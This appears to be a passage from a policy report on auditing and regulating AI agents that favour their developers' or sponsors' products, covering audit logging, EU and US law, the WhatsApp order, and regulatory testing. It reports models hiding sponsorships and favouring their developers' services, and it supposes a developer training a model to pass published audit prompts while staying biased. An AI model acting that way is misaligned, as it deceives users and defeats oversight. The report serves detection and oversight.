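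The company can then let the model choose the kind of tool and use ordinary software to choose the provider. Staff can check ten groups by hand, so the company doesn't need a filtering model, which might miss suitable tools. Among providers that meet the minimum reliability, the software could send 90% of requests to the one with the lowest cost per success, and 5% to each of the other two if they also qualify. With 1,000 requests a week, each of those two would get 50 calls, enough to detect a serious fault but not a small difference in quality.

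For every call, the log should contain:

- the request, without personal details, and the time
- the versions of the model, the system prompt and the rest of the wrapper
- the tools that the retriever returned and the order in which the model saw them
- the fingerprint of each tool's metadata
- the chosen tool, and whether the model or the software chose it
- whether the arguments were valid, whether the call succeeded, how long it took and what it cost

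The company should repeat the 300-run test every week, letting the model choose freely among the three providers. This test can reveal a change in the model or its instructions even while the software controls the live choices. The company should start a review if a tool's share moves at least 12 percentage points from the baseline. If the runs were independent and each tool's share was about one third, chance would cause roughly three false alarms a year across 30 tools. A five-point threshold would cause several every week.

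A changed fingerprint, a new owner, a new model version, or a clear fall in a tool's success rate calls for a review whatever the shares are. The live shares should stay close to the planned 90, 5 and 5%. If they do not, some requests are probably bypassing the software.

Suppose one weather tool's share in the weekly test rises from 34% to 52%. According to the log, the model and wrapper haven't changed, but the company approved a new description from the provider on Monday. The company reruns the test with the old description and the share returns to 35%, so the new wording caused the rise. It then compares the tool's results before and after the change. If the tool now covers more cities and answers more requests correctly, the higher share may be deserved. If its success rate is still 91% and the new description only adds praise, the company should restore the old description or write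 a neutral one.

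## Applying competition and consumer law to agents that choose

Someone who asks ChatGPT to recommend a laptop has to rely on the law if the answer favours the assistant's developer or a company that paid the developer. They can't shuffle the assistant's tool list or log every call, as a company can with its own agent. Legislators wrote most of the relevant EU and US rules before agents could shop or write software, so each covers only some cases.

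| Situation | Most relevant law | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A booking assistant hides a commission | Consumer law on paid placement and deception | Showing that payment changed the answer |
| An AI answer in Google Search favours Google's hotel service | EU Digital Markets Act | Unsettled treatment of AI answers |
| A standalone assistant favours its developer's shop | Abuse of dominance | Proving dominance |
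| A coding agent favours its developer's cloud | Abuse of dominance | Proving dominance, and the user's freedom to name another cloud |
| A seller invents a clinical trial to impress agents | False-advertising law | Finding the seller |

### The EU's ban on self-preferencing

Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act bars a gatekeeper from ranking its own products and services more favourably than similar ones from other companies. A gatekeeper is a large company that the European Commission has designated for a particular service, such as a search engine, a marketplace or a virtual assistant. The Act defines ranking to include the prominence a virtual assistant gives to a product, even if the assistant presents only one result. A gatekeeper's assistant that names a single hotel could therefore break the rule.

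The Commission had not designated any AI service under the Digital Markets Act by 17 July 2026, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. Generative AI is not on the Act's list of services. *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*, a paper from the International Center for Law & Economics, points out that a standalone assistant falls outside the Act, however large it grows, unless it fits a category already on the list. An agent that books hotels might count as a virtual assistant, which the Act defines broadly as software that handles requests and gives access to other services. In April 2026 the Commission said it would keep monitoring whether to designate services of this kind.

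ChatGPT has come closest to being designated a gatekeeper under the Digital Markets Act. On 31 August 2026 the Commission named it a very large online search engine under another law, the Digital Services Act, which makes big online services assess and reduce the risks they create. *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) says that gatekeeper status could follow. ChatGPT's search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, well above the 45 million monthly users needed for the Digital Markets Act to presume that a service is an important gateway. But the Act also counts business users, and the presumption normally requires three years of figures.

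The ban applies more easily to AI features inside a designated service. Google Search is designated, so the ban could cover a hotel recommendation in Search but not the same recommendation in the separate Gemini app. Even a designated coding agent might fall outside the ban, because it is unclear whether writing a company's service into a program counts as ranking it.

Other parts of the Act affect which agent people use. *Is the DMA ready for agentic AI?* explains that a gatekeeper with its own operating system must let users uninstall a preinstalled agent unless the agent is essential. The gatekeeper must also give rival agents the same access to the device's hardware and software features as its own agent has. These duties make it easier to stop using a biased agent but do not govern what any agent recommends.

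### Duties to disclose rankings and payments

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans search results that include paid placements without clearly disclosing them. If a chat answer counts as a search result, the ban would probably cover a travel assistant that promotes sponsoring airlines and hides the sponsorship, as many models did in Wu and colleagues' flight experiments. Services that let consumers search different sellers' products must also explain the main factors behind their rankings.

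Search engines have a similar duty under a 2019 EU regulation on platforms and their business users. In November 2025, the Commission proposed repealing most of that regulation, so an auditor should check whether it still applies.

Rules about ranking factors work poorly for preferences that a model learned in training. A developer might truthfully state that its assistant bases its choices on price, ratings and relevance, without knowing that the model also favours the developer's own services. The directive also protects only consumers, so it would not help a company whose coding agent picked an unsuitable database.

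The rules on labelling advertisements also have a gap. The Autorité de la concurrence cites Article 26 of the Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms to label each advertisement, name the advertiser and explain why the user is seeing it. But the Commission classed ChatGPT as a search engine, so it is doubtful that Article 26 applies. In *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, Stan (2026) adds that the designation covers ChatGPT's retrieval of information but not its conversation, and that the platform label would have given OpenAI some protection from liability. From January 2027 OpenAI will have to publish a repository of its advertisements, which will show who advertised but not whether the advertising influenced any answers.

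In the United States, the FTC can act against deceptive business practices. Under its Endorsement Guides, revised in 2023, people who recommend a product should disclose any connection to the seller that their audience would not expect and that would affect how much weight the audience gives the recommendation. The guides interpret the law but are not binding, and it is not settled how they apply to an AI assistant's answer.

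The FTC can also rely directly on the ban on deception, as it did against LendEDU, a loan comparison website. The agency alleged that LendEDU sold places in rankings that it claimed payment did not affect, and the company paid $350,000 in 2020 to settle. A company that called its shopping agent impartial while taking commissions for recommendations could face a similar case. An FTC rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from presenting a website or organisation they control as an independent source of opinions about their own products.

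None of these US rules requires an agent to choose neutrally. A company is probably not deceiving anyone if it openly tells users that its coding agent favors the company's own cloud.

### Abuse of dominance

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. The Commission used it against Google's shopping service, and it can apply to an agent without prior designation. But the investigator has to define a market and show that the company dominates it. EU courts usually presume dominance when a single company has at least half of a market. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together hold most of the market for agents, but that does not make any one of them dominant.

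One possible abuse is tying, in which a company uses a dominant product to push customers into taking another. According to ICLE's comments to the French authority, an investigator must prove that the two products are distinct, that the company dominates the market for the first, that customers have no genuine choice to take the first without the second, and that the conduct can exclude competitors. With a coding agent, the lack of choice would be hard to prove, because a programmer can usually tell the agent to use another company's cloud. An investigator might do better to argue that the agent discriminates against the company's rivals.

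US antitrust law can punish a monopolist for excluding rivals, but it has no general ban on self-preferencing.

### The order to reopen WhatsApp

The Commission has already used Article 102 to protect competition between assistants. Until January 2026, people could talk to ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke through Meta's WhatsApp (Ribera, 2026, *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*). Under terms Meta announced in October 2025, only its own assistant, Meta AI, could stay, though ordinary businesses could still use AI for supporting tasks such as customer service.

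Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in December 2025, and the Commission opened its own investigation the same month. In March 2026 Meta readmitted rival assistants for a fee. The Commission concluded that the fee had the same effect as the ban, according to the law firm Houthoff's *A rare show of force* (2026).

On 9 June the European Commission ordered Meta to restore free access to WhatsApp until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The Commission can impose an interim measure like this before it has fully proved an infringement, as long as there is an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable harm to competition.

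Meta argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp, that technical pressures justified excluding them, and that the fee had restored meaningful access. The Commission rejected all three arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, which summarises the full decision. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that Meta planned to appeal. The company objected that OpenAI and other very large companies would be able to use for free a product that many European businesses pay for.

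Meta's objection has some force for ChatGPT, which reaches most of its users without WhatsApp, but less for small assistants that have no other large distribution channel. Ribera said the fee was too high for competitors to sustain, but she gave no figures when she announced the order.

The Commission acted about eight months after Meta announced its policy, much faster than in the Google Shopping case. But Meta had put the exclusion in its published terms, and a slight preference in a model's recommendations would be much harder to prove. The WhatsApp order also does not regulate recommendations.

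### What the French authority recommends

The Autorité de la concurrence's Opinion 26-A-05 deals with recommendations more directly. It warns that the developer of a popular agent could favour its own services or those of its partners, for example by refusing to carry a competitor's app or imposing stricter conditions on it. The authority is also concerned about developers' control over which offers users see. An agent typically shows only a few offers, and online shops told the authority they do not understand how agents choose those offers. One retailer asked for an explanation of the rankings and a way to contest them.

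Developers assured the authority that advertisements cannot technically affect their agents' answers, but gave it no such assurance about other commercial partnerships. A company can keep every advertisement out of its answers and still give a partner better access or prominence.

The opinion also describes how one biased choice could lead to many biased purchases. Suppose an agent picks its developer's brand of coffee and then reorders it every month without checking the alternatives. The agent would keep buying that brand even if a cheaper or better coffee appeared, and the user might never look at the choice again.

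The authority asks competition enforcers to watch especially closely the parameters that influence how agents select, rank or recommend services. It wants regulators to use existing law fully before they ask for new legislation. If new problems need specific measures, it prefers guidelines or structured talks with companies, and says any new legislation should come from the EU. It also recommends that PEReN, the French government's centre for analysing digital platforms, run technical experiments.

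Most participants in the authority's consultation also preferred to rely on existing law. About 40 organisations contributed, and many had a commercial interest in the outcome, so their agreement is weak evidence that current law is sufficient. The authority's better argument is speed, since the Italian and EU orders against Meta took months, while legislation usually takes years.

The Autorité de la concurrence wrote the opinion to analyse the sector and identify risks. The opinion does not accuse any company of breaking the law, and the Autorité states that it does not prejudge later enforcement. It also leaves out the relationship between agents and search engines. An auditor can cite it to explain why a kind of favouritism might harm competition, but not as proof that Google, OpenAI or anyone else has practised it.

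### When a shop keeps agents out

A shop can influence an agent's choices by blocking it. According to the French opinion, Amazon has blocked agents made by Google, Meta, Perplexity and OpenAI. Goswami reports in *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (2026) that Amazon also banned Meta's newer assistant, Muse, in September 2026, while Shopify, which provides software for online shops, welcomed it.

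Suppose Amazon sells a blender for $40 but blocks AI agents, and the cheapest shop that allows them charges $46. An agent that recommends the $46 blender has made the best choice available to it, so it would pass any test limited to the shops it can access, but the user pays $6 more than necessary. An auditor should therefore record which shops blocked the agent and check some of their prices by hand. Otherwise the auditor may wrongly conclude that the agent disfavours Amazon.

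Blocking also protects Amazon's own shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping. Users who want an agent to search Amazon's full catalogue may have to use the one Amazon built.

Amazon has legitimate reasons to control access. In its legal dispute with Perplexity, Amazon accused the company of disguising its Comet browser's agent to enter customers' accounts. Amazon says shops must be able to identify agents to protect personal data and service quality. Perplexity replies that Amazon mainly wants to protect its advertising income. Agents that go straight to a product see fewer advertisements and suggestions for extra purchases than people who browse.

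In March 2026, a US court ordered Perplexity to stop its agent from shopping on Amazon. Perplexity appealed, and as of July the order was on hold during the appeal. Article 6(5) covers how Amazon ranks products in its own shop, not whether it admits outside agents, so it would not settle this dispute.

The Open Markets Institute, a US research and advocacy group opposed to monopolies, proposes requiring Amazon to give all agent providers equal access, much as telephone companies had to connect their competitors' calls. An independent body would set security standards, so Amazon could still refuse a dangerous agent but could not use security as a pretext. This seems a reasonable compromise, though someone would have to pay for certification, and a costly test would favour large developers.

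### The dispute over early rules

Supporters of early rules fear that a few companies will control most of what people buy and read through agents. Colville (2026) argues in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* that such companies could charge merchants high commissions and favour partners and advertisers. Google, Microsoft and Meta start with an advantage because many people already use their other products. If regulators wait until users have stored years of personal data with one agent, switching may be too difficult for competition to recover.

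*AI Neutrality* (2026), a report from Vanderbilt University, proposes requiring providers of large models to treat the companies that build on those models neutrally, much as net neutrality rules were meant to stop broadband companies from favouring certain websites. An AI company could not, for example, give its own travel assistant better access to its model than a competing travel company gets. But equal access would not remove a preference that the model had learned.

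ICLE argues that broad new rules would be premature. Integration can improve a product and save users time, as when an assistant works directly with files in an office program. OpenAI and Anthropic became leading companies even though Google and Meta had far more user data, which suggests that established companies cannot easily take over this market. ICLE also thinks people benefit less when others use the same AI model than when others join the same social network, so one company is less likely to dominate. Detailed rules could lock in today's product designs while companies are still experimenting.

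ICLE acknowledges that acting too late is also a risk. However, its best evidence concerns competition between agents and does little to show whether an agent chooses fairly among other companies' products. Even if OpenAI is a successful newcomer, its models can still favour OpenAI's services, as GPT-5.4 Mini did in VIBench.

Both sides also rely on users to leave an agent that treats them badly. Users can do so only if they notice the bad treatment, and most people in *The Invisible Hand*'s small human study did not notice that a service had been replaced. Rules that help people and auditors detect favouritism would therefore be useful even if ICLE is right about competition, and would restrict product design much less than a ban on integration would.

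### How a regulator could check compliance

Requiring operators to disclose commercial ties is the least restrictive remedy. A regulator could demand a list of every company that pays the agent's operator, ask the agent thousands of shopping questions, and count how often it recommends one of those companies without a label. The disclosure rule should set a fixed form and place for the label so that software can recognise it, because AI judges often give conflicting results on whether a reply conceals a sponsorship. Correct labels would still not show whether the payments changed the recommendations. To test that, the regulator would need a version of the agent without the sponsors' instructions, and only the operator can supply one.

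Audit access could provide some of this evidence. Under Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, approved researchers can request internal data from ChatGPT's search service to study systemic risks, a category that includes harm to consumer protection. Other researchers can get data that is already publicly accessible on the service. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, is using approved access to study whether Google's AI Overviews take readers away from news sites. Researchers studying self-preferencing could request records of which offers ChatGPT retrieved and which it showed. OpenAI might resist requests about conversations without a search, but Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a related system whose risks the company must assess.

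A duty of loyalty would go further. Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, by Sally Hubbard, recommends that AI agents doing the work of human representatives owe their clients similar legal duties. A human agent generally may not take a secret commission from the other side. Under this duty, a travel company could not instruct its assistant, as in the flight experiments, to promote sponsors' flights over similar, cheaper ones without the customer's informed consent.

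A regulator could test an agent's loyalty with requests that have one clearly best answer, as in *CAVEAT*, and run them with and without a commission. This would catch obvious breaches. It would work less well when a customer has to trade price against comfort, because the agent could defend several choices. The law would also have to specify who is responsible when one company builds the model and another writes its instructions, and whether customers can waive the duty by accepting the terms of service.

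Open protocols would make it easier for small shops to reach agents. The French authority wants companies to develop them openly, so that no dominant company controls them. A regulator could check whether a protocol is open in practice by setting up a test shop and following the published instructions. It could then measure how long admission takes and how often agents retrieve the shop's products compared with identical products from a partner. A shop that is admitted may still make no sales, because the agent can rank it last.

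To enforce a ban on self-preferencing, the regulator should measure an assistant's choices before and after its developer makes changes to comply. Suppose that an assistant chooses its developer's booking service in 40% of 1,000 runs, while unaffiliated assistants choose it in 25%. After the changes, the assistant's rate falls to 31% and the unaffiliated rate stays at 25%. The gap has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 6, with a margin of error of about 4 points if there are 1,000 independent runs on each side, so the assistant probably still favors the service, though less than before. The developer should then have a chance to show that its service is better for these requests, for example with records of prices and failed bookings.

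The regulator should run these tests on the consumer product without warning and repeat them after every major update, because a company could otherwise pass with one version and release another. The regulator should also avoid publishing the exact requests, since a developer could train its model to answer those neutrally and leave its other recommendations unchanged.
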